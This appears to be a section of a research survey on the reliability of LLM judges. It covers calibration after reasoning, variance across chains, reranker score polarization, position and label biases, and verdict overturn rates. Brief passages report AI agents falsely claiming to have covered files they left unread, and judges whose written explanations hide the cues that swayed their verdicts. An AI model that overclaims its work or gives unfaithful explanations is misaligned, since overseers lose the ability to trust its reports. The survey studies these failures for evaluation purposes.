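An evaluator can use a judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to a person to check. This works only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. After the judge writes out its reasoning, the probability of the verdict token is a poor guide because it is usually close to 1 for both easy and hard items.

### Doubt within a chain and between chains

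Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from which chain the judge happens to write. Its overall probability of a verdict averages over all possible chains, and the probability read after one chain can be far from that average. Suppose that seven chains in ten end with a probability of 0.98 for A and the other three with 0.02 for A, or 0.98 for B. The overall probability of A is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.69, but no single chain gives a probability near that. If A is better on 69% of such items, a verdict from one chain is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.31), even though its stated confidence is 98%.

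The variance of the verdict shows how much of the doubt goes missing. With A coded as 1 and B as 0, it splits into two parts:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) over the chains + variance of p between the chains

Here p is the probability of A after a given chain. The table compares the judge above with one whose chains always leave the verdict uncertain. For both judges, the overall probability of A is 0.69.

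| Probability of A after the chain | Within chains | Between chains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 in seven chains of ten, 0.02 in three | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.69 in every chain | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

One read of the verdict token's probability is enough if every chain leaves the verdict undecided. If the chains decide the verdict, one read misses about 90% of the variance, so the evaluator has to sample more chains. Averaging the probabilities from ten of the first judge's chains estimates its overall probability with a standard error of 0.14. Counting the chains' verdicts instead raises the error only to 0.15.

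Reading the judge's confidence from a verdict forced before any reasoning doesn't recover the average either, because the judge's initial leaning may be quite different from the verdicts its reasoning chains would reach.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) applies the same kind of split to prompts, separating disagreement between runs of one prompt from disagreement between different wordings. It measures uncertainty as the chance that two independent runs give different verdicts, which is 43% for both judges in the table. It also warns that using only a few runs per wording exaggerates the effect of wording, because two wordings with identical probabilities will still produce different samples by chance, and its method corrects for this.

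### Judges that disagree with themselves

Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, tested the averaging formula on a judge of mathematical solutions. Qwen2-Math-72B read 1,152 solution steps, of which 129 contained an error, and said for each step whether it was wrong. For every step, the researchers sampled ten chains, read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after each, and averaged them. They then measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average:

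entropy = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy in bits is 0 when the judge is certain and 1 when it is evenly split. Much like variance, it divides into a part within chains and a part between them. For the judge with chains at 0.98 and 0.02, the total is 0.89, with 0.14 within chains and 0.75 between them.

Total entropy predicted the judge's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.68. The between-chain part alone did almost as well, and better than the within-chain part, as the averaging argument predicts. The judge also assessed itself by comparing its verdict with ten alternatives and rating whether it was true. These ratings had an AUROC of 0.33, which is worse than chance. The judge tended to rate its mistakes higher than its correct verdicts.

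Averaging the ten verdicts' probabilities worked better than counting the verdicts, which suggests that this judge's reasoning often left the verdict somewhat uncertain. The prompt specified brief reasoning, so a longer analysis might have settled more of the verdicts.

An AUROC of 0.68 is still modest. A method that ignored the verdicts and measured only how similar the ten texts were reached 0.66, a difference within the variation between runs. The judge was also weak. With reasoning, it was right on 77% of steps, while calling every step correct would have been right on 89%. It was, however, better at finding errors with reasoning than without (an F1 score of 0.40 against 0.35).

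A much stronger judge gave far more consistent verdicts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge reports by AI agents that had left files unread. It classified each report as disclosing the unread files, omitting them or claiming to have covered everything. Each of the 774 reports was judged eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91% of reports, and a single verdict matched the most common one for that report 98% of the time.

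Such a judge is reproducible but not necessarily accurate. If it misreads a report the same way every time, all eight verdicts will agree and be wrong. Disagreement could flag only 69 of the 774 reports for checking, so any mistakes among the other 705 would stay hidden. The non-thinking Qwen3 judges of Jayarao and colleagues had a similar problem, since a majority vote hardly improved them.

### The same training data with and without reasoning

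If reasoning concentrates a judge's probabilities, it should also make the judge's scores worse for ranking. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, using rerankers, which sort the passages found by a search engine by relevance to the query. This type of reranker is a pointwise judge. It reads the query and one passage, and its score is the probability of "true" (relevant) against "false".

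Jedidi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on about 386,000 examples. The standard version learned to answer "true" or "false" immediately. The reasoning version learned from the same examples to write a reasoning chain first, imitating chains from DeepSeek-R1. They also ran the reasoning version with its reasoning switched off, by prefilling a sentence stating that it had finished thinking.

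Each version reordered the top 100 passages from a keyword search. The table shows NDCG@10, which measures how well the top ten results are ordered and gives the most credit for putting highly relevant passages first. A perfect order scores 100. The MS MARCO figures are averages over five sets of web search queries that are similar to the training data. BRIGHT has 12 sets of queries that require reasoning to find the right passage.

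| Model size | Version | MS MARCO | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Standard | 61.3 | 19.0 |
| | Reasoning | 55.9 | 15.6 |
| | Reasoning switched off | 56.7 | 11.6 |
| 3B | Standard | 61.5 | 24.6 |
| | Reasoning | 57.8 | 23.6 |
| | Reasoning switched off | 58.3 | 23.4 |
| 7B | Standard | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| | Reasoning | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| | Reasoning switched off | 58.8 | 30.8 |

The standard version beat the reasoning version at every size on both benchmarks. The reasoning version did better on some individual sets, including competition mathematics, where it was ahead at all three sizes. Switching the reasoning off improved the MS MARCO ranking at every size, but on BRIGHT it helped only the 7B model and lowered the 1.5B model's score by four points.

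The BRIGHT results for the 1.5B and 3B models deserve little weight. The keyword search already scored 27.0 before any reranking because it used queries that GPT-4 had expanded. The rerankers saw only the original queries, so every version at these two sizes made the order worse.

The 7B scores on one MS MARCO set show the loss of gradations. The standard version put 11.4% of its scores between 0.1 and 0.9, while the reasoning version put almost none there. With its reasoning switched off, the reasoning version put 21.4% in that range.

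One passage shows how this happens. The query was how to help a jammed finger, and the passage compared jammed fingers with broken ones, mentioning in passing that a splint can treat both. The reasoning chain described the passage as "somewhat relevant", covered what was missing, and ended with the verdict "true". The passage then scored 0.999. It scored 0.810 with the reasoning version when reasoning was switched off, and 0.374 with the standard version.

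### Better at classifying, worse at ranking

Jedidi and colleagues also used the 7B models as classifiers, counting any score above 0.5 as "relevant". Although reasoning made the model's ranking worse, it improved classification on four of the five MS MARCO sets. On the first set, the model's F1 score was 73.2 with reasoning and 70.2 with reasoning turned off.

A classifier only has to put each passage on the right side of the cutoff, but a ranking also depends on the order of passages on the same side. On the set where Jedidi and colleagues examined the scores, the reasoning version scored 29% of passages above 0.9. For an average query, about 29 of the 100 passages are therefore candidates for ten places, and the differences in probability between them are tiny.

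Suppose ten of those 29 passages answer the query fully and 19 only partly. If their scores are nearly equal, three or four of the full answers will land in the top ten by chance. Another reranker might give the partial answers 0.7 and wrongly give five irrelevant passages 0.6. It makes five more classification errors but ranks all ten full answers first. A safety filter that must keep false alarms rare also needs a reliable order among its highest scores.

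Averaging the reasoning version's scores over eight chains moved 20% of them back to between 0.1 and 0.9. Its ranking score rose from 57.4 to 59.2 on MS MARCO and from 27.8 to 30.7 on BRIGHT, while its classification barely changed. This is good evidence that a single chain's score leaves out useful uncertainty. Averaging nearly closed the gap with the standard version on BRIGHT, but it recovered less than two points of the five-point gap on MS MARCO, so something else must account for the rest. The standard version was also the better classifier on all five sets, which probably explains part of it.

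These rerankers score passages written by people and learned only from "true" or "false" labels. General-purpose judges may lose less on longer scales, though Wang and colleagues measured a similar narrowing in their judges.

### Three attempts to repair the scores

Training might teach a reasoning judge to keep its gradations. In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) first checked whether larger models or better reasoning would remove the problem. They trained Qwen rerankers of up to 32 billion parameters and repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. Direct scoring beat reasoning in almost every comparison. With Qwen3-32B, it led by 73.7 to 70.1 on an MS MARCO set and by 24.6 to 23.0 on BRIGHT. The one exception among the trained models was Qwen2.5-14B, which did half a point better on BRIGHT with reasoning.

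Training on chains from Gemini 3 Pro instead of DeepSeek-R1 didn't close the gap, although human annotators preferred Gemini's reasoning in 70% of 200 comparisons. The results before training were more mixed, and Qwen2.5-7B ranked BRIGHT passages better with reasoning (15.3) than without it (11.1).

Chen and colleagues then tried three repairs on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The last column shows how far the repaired reasoning version still trailed direct scoring in NDCG@10.

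| Repair | Purpose | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that rewards the correct label | Better classification | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| Training on scores from 0 to 4 as well as true or false | More gradations | 2.0 to 11.3 on MS MARCO |
| A second model that reads the chain and only gives the score | Separating scoring from writing | 0.4 to 7.9 |

The first repair gave the clearest result, with classification accuracy that matched or exceeded direct scoring in eight of nine comparisons, but ranking was still worse in all nine. The graded labels improved both kinds of reranker. On one MS MARCO set, the 14B reasoning version scored 70.7 with them, compared with 69.9 for a direct scorer trained only on true and false. But a direct scorer trained on the graded labels scored 73.3.

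Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the form the information takes. The model's internal activations can represent relevance as a matter of degree, but a chain consists of discrete words such as "somewhat relevant", so a score that depends on the chain loses some of the gradations. They compare this to the data-processing inequality, an information theory theorem that processing a signal cannot add information to it.

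The theorem would apply strictly only if the scorer saw only the chain. The model can also read the query and passage when it gives its score, so it has the information but uses it poorly. Chen and colleagues call their account heuristic and accept that other designs might do better. A simpler explanation may be enough. In the training data, the label agrees with the chain's conclusion, so the model learns to copy that conclusion.

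Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to write its label both before and after the reasoning. Ranking by the second label instead of the first lowered the score from 72.7 to 68.2 on an MS MARCO set and from 22.0 to 19.5 on BRIGHT. They attribute the drop to the reasoning in between. But the second label always repeats the first, so copying alone could have made the model more certain of it, regardless of the text between them.

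All three repairs still take the score from a single chain rather than averaging over several. The variance calculation suggests averaging as the remedy, and this worked fairly well for Jedidi and colleagues.

### Token probabilities and agreement in question answering

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of confidence comes from question answering. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) had four vision-language models answer questions about images, with and without reasoning. They measured confidence by the probability of the written answer and by agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better) without reasoning and then with it, averaged over four sets of questions.

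| Model | Answer probability | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.51 → 0.33 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.24 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.31 → 0.21 |
| InternVL3-9B | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| Mean of the four | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.24 |

Reasoning worsened the calibration of the answer's probability in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set but improved the calibration of agreement in all 16. The better measure changes once a model reasons. On average, the answer's probability without reasoning (0.25) was about as well calibrated as agreement with reasoning (0.24), but measuring agreement requires generating ten answers instead of one.

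Welch and colleagues trace the false certainty to the chain naming the answer before the model gives it. They call this implicit answer conditioning. To test it, they took 3,900 of Qwen3-VL-8B's chains, blanked out every mention of the final answer, and recalculated that answer's probability. They then checked how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

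| Condition | Separation of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full chain | 0.141 |
| Chain with the answer blanked out | 0.475 |
| Chain with random words blanked out | 0.210 |

Removing the answer from the chain restored nearly all of the lost separation, so in this case the chain's conclusion caused most of the loss. On mathematical questions, blanking out random words made results considerably worse, probably because it broke the calculation. Longer chains went with lower confidence, so length does not explain the loss.

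*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) ran into the same problem with text questions. The plan was to compare how well token probabilities and stated confidence matched the correct answers, but a reasoning chain that already names option C strongly biases the probability of C.

Neither experiment involved judges, so the size of the effect may differ for them. The mechanism probably carries over, since a judge's reasoning also tends to name the preferred response before the verdict. Xu likewise concludes that a verdict with almost no probability at the final token may still have been a candidate earlier in the judge's reasoning.

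### Confidence stated in words

An evaluator can also ask the judge how confident it is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compares these stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs of responses. Where the token probability of A was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but A was better in only 61% of those pairs. Where the stated probability was above 0.8, it averaged 0.88, and A was better in 76%. Over five bands of confidence, the average gap between the probability and how often A was better was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones.

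Stated probabilities were less useful in the middle of the range. As the average stated probability rose from 0.29 to 0.43 to 0.69, the share of pairs in which A was better rose from 41% to 53%, then fell to 46%. An evaluator could give some weight to this judge's confident statements, but should treat most of the others as "don't know".

Other evidence on whether reasoning improves stated confidence comes from question answering. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had models answer a question, reason about their confidence and choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Six reasoning models were better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published results for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error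 and the true count may differ somewhat.

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement in calibration. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than its counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but its calibration error was lower (0.21 against 0.25). Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to trying alternatives and going back over earlier steps. When they cut the reasoning off at different points, calibration was better the later they cut it off. Removing the alternatives and backtracking made calibration worse.

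This is compatible with the opposite result for token probabilities. The answer token only has to match the chain's conclusion, but a stated confidence can also reflect doubts raised during the reasoning, such as another answer that the model seriously considered before rejecting.

More reasoning doesn't always help, however. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points over low effort and cut the calibration error by 5.5. SimpleQA tests factual recall, and longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. On that test, accuracy rose only a little and the calibration error grew by much more.

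Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions the models got wrong at every level of effort. The calibration error on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy here is zero by selection, so the error equals the average confidence, and the rise means that the models became somewhat surer of their wrong answers. They may also have become surer of their right answers, which this comparison leaves out.

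Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a task closer to a judge's scoring. The model read statements from the United Nations climate panel's reports and predicted whether experts had rated their confidence in each one as low, medium, high or very high. As its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the experts' confidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. This shows that reasoning can push scores upwards, but the study didn't measure how sure the model was of its own predictions.

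Poor calibration also affects large commercial models used as judges. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines overconfidence in 14 models on JudgeBench, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes overconfidence as systematic and takes confidence from a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations. This method needs neither repeated sampling nor the judge's own estimate of its confidence.

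When the activations are unavailable, having a model reread the reasoning may improve the confidence estimate. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence estimate without changing the answer. Telling the copy to look for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident after reviewing its reasoning, so anyone using this method would have to test it on each judge before relying on it.

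## Which verdict survives changes to the input

A judge's preference should not depend on the order of the responses, the prompt's claims about who wrote them, or the wording of the instructions. Reasoning might help with this, but it could affect three separate properties: whether the judge gives the same verdict when the same prompt is rerun, whether it gives the same verdict after an irrelevant change, and whether the verdict is right.

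A single-token readout is repeatable because the same prompt gives nearly the same probabilities every time, but its verdict can still change with the order of the answers. Llama-3.1-8B's single-token verdicts flipped on 58% of JudgeBench pairs when Villuri and colleagues swapped the two answers. Written verdicts can also be repeatable yet depend on order. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a judge compare 800 pairs of answers 20 times each, and estimated that a rerun returns its usual verdict at least 97% of the time. When they swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama-3-8B on 76%.

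A verdict can also survive every irrelevant change and still be wrong, as can happen when a judge calls every pair a tie. Stability may even mean that the judge overlooks something relevant. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion for responses in health conversations, which should have reversed the verdict each time. The verdict changed for only 17% of responses by Gemma and 32% of those by Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so a few may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain figures this low.

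To measure the effect of a change, an evaluator has to know how often the verdict would have changed anyway. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, have the judge assess each item twice under each of two equivalent instructions. They then compare two rates of agreement:

cost of rewording = agreement between reruns − agreement between wordings

If a judge gives the same verdict on 98% of reruns and 90% of rewordings, rewording lowers agreement by 8 points. This difference is misleading for very noisy judges. A judge that picks between two verdicts at random gives the same verdict half the time in both cases, so the difference is zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where agreement between reruns is below 90%.

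### Irrelevant cues with thinking on and off

Jayarao and colleagues altered a sample of 1,000 RewardBench comparisons and ran Qwen3-4B on them with thinking mode off and on. In the bandwagon test, they added a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the responses. In the identity test, they attributed a response to Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert. In the diversity test, they attributed it to a member of a demographic group. For the random cue, they added a sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same. Each figure is an average over the four RewardBench categories, except in the last row, which covers only difficult chat and reasoning.

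| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (reversed order) | 83.4 | 91.3 | 7.9 |
| Bandwagon | 86.6 | 91.8 | 5.2 |
| Identity | 91.2 | 93.2 | 2.0 |
| Diversity | 87.8 | 93.2 | 5.4 |
| Random sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 | 4.6 |
| Longer rejected response | 73.9 | 83.5 | 9.6 |

The average gain is about 6 points, or 5 without the last row, where another model had padded out the rejected response.

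Most of the improvement is on the reasoning items. Across the first five changes, thinking raised consistency by 13 points on those items, 5 on difficult chat, 2 on safety and almost none on ordinary chat. On both kinds of chat, the identity cue changed slightly more verdicts with thinking on than with it off.

Consistency follows a similar pattern to accuracy, and for response order the two are mathematically linked. If a verdict flips when the responses are swapped, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the share of flipped pairs can't exceed twice the error rate. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B was right on 96.1% of the reasoning items, which limits flips to about 8% (the measured rate was 3.6%). Much of the gain in consistency may therefore come from the judge working out more of the answers. The gain is weaker evidence that thinking makes a judge less sensitive to order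 when it can't tell which response is better.

Some of the changed verdicts are probably variation between runs, since both modes sampled their text. With thinking off, the sentence about the animal shelter changed 10.8% of verdicts, more than the 8.8% that changed when the prompt named an author. A rerun of the unaltered prompts would have shown how many verdicts change by chance. Forced reads can inflate bias, but this does not affect the position result.

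### Larger reasoning judges

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. DeepSeek-R1 is related to DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70B is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that learned to reason by imitating R1. The researchers added either a false claim that most people favoured the wrong answer or a reference to an authority supporting that answer. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same, averaged over four sets of human preferences or four subjects of factual multiple-choice questions. Each column lists the reasoning model second.

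| Added claim | Task | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Llama 3.3 → R1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Preferences | 67 → 77 | 61 → 67 |
| Majority | Facts | 81 → 88 | 76 → 61 |
| Authority | Preferences | 91 → 90 | 94 → 83 |
| Authority | Facts | 55 → 80 | 55 → 39 |

R1 was more stable than V3 in three of the four rows, but R1-70B was less stable than Llama in three of the four. Imitating another model's reasoning apparently doesn't give a model the same robustness. The related models also differ in other ways besides whether they reason, and the measurements are noisy. For example, V3's accuracy on one preference set, with no claim added, was 70% in one experiment and 54% in another. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, was the most stable model when the majority claim appeared with preference data, keeping 90% of its verdicts.

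Wang, Lou and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models favour the later response, but V3, which isn't a reasoning model, favours it far more strongly than R1 does. On the preference data, R1 was right 70% of the time when the better response came first and 81% when it came second, compared with 55% and 89% for V3. This bias therefore doesn't come from reasoning, which may even have weakened it. However, reasoning models were more likely to choose the second response when a phrase that mimics their reasoning, such as "wait, let me think about it", appeared between the two.

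More recent models' verdicts still depend on the order of the options. *Tampered ML* (2026) has models choose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw, and they often pick the original in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time, yet its verdicts were among those most clearly affected by order. A model can therefore identify a flaw when the designs appear in one order and miss it when they are swapped.

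### Explanations on easy and hard pairs

Feng and colleagues tested 13 judges with and without an explanation before the verdict. Each of their 650 questions has six answers, and the judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality.

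The main measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs on which the two orders give incompatible verdicts, including a preference in one order and a tie in the other. The second measure, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each in both orders, has zero instability, but no ranking fits its verdicts. Making them fit requires changing two verdicts, one for each order of a single pair.

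In practice, violation adds little information beyond instability. Every unstable pair requires at least one change, so Qwen3-4B's instability of 38.8% on hard pairs already implies at least 5.8 changes per question, close to its measured violation of 6.1. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) also finds that circular preferences largely reflect the same indecision as position flips.

The table shows instability in per cent for eight of the judges, first with an explanation before the verdict and then with the verdict alone. Lower is better.

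| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 → 8.2 | 25.0 → 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 → 14.2 | 39.6 → 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 → 12.9 | 46.7 → 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 → 15.2 | 50.2 → 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 → 12.9 | 38.8 → 38.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 → 18.0 | 41.3 → 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3 → 19.1 | 41.5 → 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 → 36.4 | 57.3 → 62.5 |

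On easy pairs, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent without the explanation. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent, three hardly changed and three clearly improved.

Feng and colleagues attribute the split to differences in the judges' ability. A weak judge that has to answer at once may not have compared the answers properly, so it falls back on their position. Writing an explanation forces it to consider both. A stronger judge may recognise the better answer without writing one. On hard pairs, an explanation could even make it less consistent, because two similar answers differ in many small ways and each new explanation may stress a different one. This account also fits the finding that instability fell by 16% when a judge wrote a single set of criteria for each question and used it for every pair.

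Ability can't fully explain these differences, though. GPT-4o-mini is not a strong model, but it improved without the explanation, and Qwen3-4B stayed about as stable while the larger Qwen3-30B became far less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 reason before they reply even when the prompt asks for the verdict alone, so their steady results don't show that they don't need reasoning. A judge can also become more stable by declaring more ties, without getting better at telling the answers apart.

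More consistent judges tend to be more accurate. Across the 13 judges, the Spearman correlation between instability and the error rate on LLMBar's adversarial pairs was 0.80. But training can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. The reasoning judge JudgeLRM-7B was unstable on 64% of hard pairs, compared with 82% for the model it was trained from, yet it was less accurate than that model when Qian and colleagues retested them.

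### Wording and format

Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. Rewording lowered agreement on all four of their tasks. The drop was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, at about three times the next largest. It remained the largest when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, so the number of possible scores doesn't fully explain it. The experiment doesn't compare readouts, but it suggests that the wording of the prompt matters more for scores than for choices.

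The majority verdict over many runs can still depend on the prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two prompts with the same meaning 20 times each on ten questions. The two prompts produced the same majority verdict on eight questions with GPT-4o-mini and seven with GPT-4.1-mini. One prompt included step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording, and ten questions are too few for a precise estimate.

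Explanations barely improve the agreement between a judge's scores and its choices. Feng and colleagues checked how often the answer that scored higher when judged separately also won the direct comparison. On average across their judges, scores and choices agreed on 64% of easy pairs with explanations and 61% without. On hard pairs, agreement was 34% either way.

Whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict is also a choice of format. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four ordinary models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and decided who was at fault. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of the verdicts on 100 unedited posts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate part of the input for general instructions, changed about as many (22.5%), even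 though that move has no bearing on the moral question.

Rerunning the original prompt changed only 8.3% of verdicts, but that figure comes from the full set of 2,939 posts. The smaller sample gave equal weight to four kinds of verdict, so it contained many posts where the model had blamed everyone or no one. When the researchers edited the text of the posts, these verdicts flipped 2.7 times as often as those that blamed one side. These harder cases probably explain part of the gap between 8% and 23%.

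Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models on a larger sample of 1,200 original and edited posts. On average, 19.4% of their verdicts changed, from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. That average is slightly below the 22 to 28% for the ordinary models, but the mix of texts was different, so it is at best weak evidence that long reasoning makes verdicts more stable.

### Checking and difficulty

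Three of the reasoning models expose their reasoning, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva searched it for verification, such as comparing the conclusion with the facts or reconsidering a first impression. Verdicts agreed across all three protocols (the ways of presenting the instructions) in 37.9% of scenarios where verification appeared under every protocol, compared with 76.2% of scenarios where it never appeared.

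This doesn't show that checking makes a judge unstable. Suppose that clear dilemmas get the same verdict under every protocol 85% of the time and ambiguous ones 30% of the time, whatever the judge writes. If ambiguous dilemmas make up 85% of the cases with verification and 15% of those without, agreement would be:

with verification: 0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 85% = 38%

without verification: 0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 85% = 77%

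These invented figures are close to the real ones, even though verification has no effect in the example. Verification could even help with ambiguous dilemmas and still be associated with lower agreement overall.

The data support this explanation. When one model verified its answer to a dilemma, the others did so on the same dilemma 85% of the time, which suggests that the dilemma prompted the checking. Models also agreed with each other less often on the dilemmas with the most verification (24.6%) than on those with none (81.7%). *Pair Difficulty Matters* found a similar link in judgments of how easy texts are for students to understand, where the order of the two texts mattered mostly when they were close.

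A correlation can also make reasoning look more helpful than it is. *Value Leakage* (2026) finds that longer reasoning usually goes with less biased estimates. But most models also reason for longer when their first estimate conflicts with their values, and that starting point, rather than the extra reasoning, may explain the lower bias.

A better test is to change the amount of reasoning while keeping the question fixed. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) did this with five frontier models. Thinking made moral verdicts less dependent on people's demographic details in three of them and more dependent in none. The amount of reasoning differed greatly between models, from an average of 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

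Thinking helped less in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), where three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B evaluated sources of information. The way a source presented its methods influenced the models with or without thinking, and thinking did not help them tell valid statistics from impossible ones.

Short explanations from small models can increase position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to explain their economic choices before making them. The estimated position bias grew in all four, and in Qwen3-8B it also reversed direction. By contrast, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek's reasoning models were less affected by a document's position when answering questions from several documents. Neither experiment involved judging responses, but together the results fit the earlier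 distinction between a few prompted sentences and the long reasoning of a model trained for it.

### Cues that the explanation leaves out

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether a judge's written reasons reveal an irrelevant influence on its verdict. The researchers attached labels to responses and then swapped them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories.

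With the label "written recently (in 2025)" on the first answer and a 1950 label on the second, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answer 42% of the time. This difference of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. The other differences were smaller:

| Judge | Answers, recent label on first → on second | Stories, recent label on first → on second |
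|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 → 42 | 77 → 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 → 42 | 77 → 73 |

Claims about authorship also affected the verdicts. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the prompt attributed it to an expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were reversed. Both judges favoured text labelled as human-written over text labelled as written by a language model. Some of these effects amount to only three or four pairs in a hundred, but Gemini's preference for stories with a human label was 22 points.

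The explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label in any condition. A date can be a legitimate reason to distrust a factual answer, since an answer from 1950 may be obsolete, but a judge that used the date for this reason should have included it in its explanation. The date is less clearly relevant to a story.

The experiment shows that an explanation can look entirely reasonable when the verdict depends on something else. The prompt asked for the chosen response first and the reason second, so the written explanation couldn't have influenced the verdict, and whether reasoning beforehand would have weakened the effect of the labels remains untested. Detecting this effect requires swapping the labels and running the judge again, which works for both token probabilities and written verdicts.

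## Whether reasoning changes the decision

A reasoning chain comes before the verdict, unlike the explanations in the experiment with date and author labels, but it may affect the verdict just as little. The judge may settle on a verdict while processing the prompt and then generate a chain that leads to it.

An evaluator can check this by getting two verdicts from the same judge on the same items, one given at once and one after reasoning. The overturn rate is the share of items on which the two differ. With only two possible verdicts, each change is either a correction (from wrong to right) or a new error (from right to wrong), so:

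overturn rate = corrections + new errors

change in accuracy = corrections − new errors

Suppose a judge gives single-token verdicts on 1,000 items and gets 700 right. Reasoning then overturns 120 of the 1,000 verdicts, correcting 80 and making 40 wrong.

| | Right after reasoning | Wrong after reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at once | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| Wrong at once | 80 | 220 | 300 |
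| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 74%, but it changes 12% of the verdicts. Among 1,000 verdicts, 40 corrections and no new errors would produce the same gain, while 60 corrections and 60 new errors would also change 12% of the verdicts but leave accuracy at 70%. A reader who knows only the two accuracies can be sure only that at least 4% of the verdicts changed.

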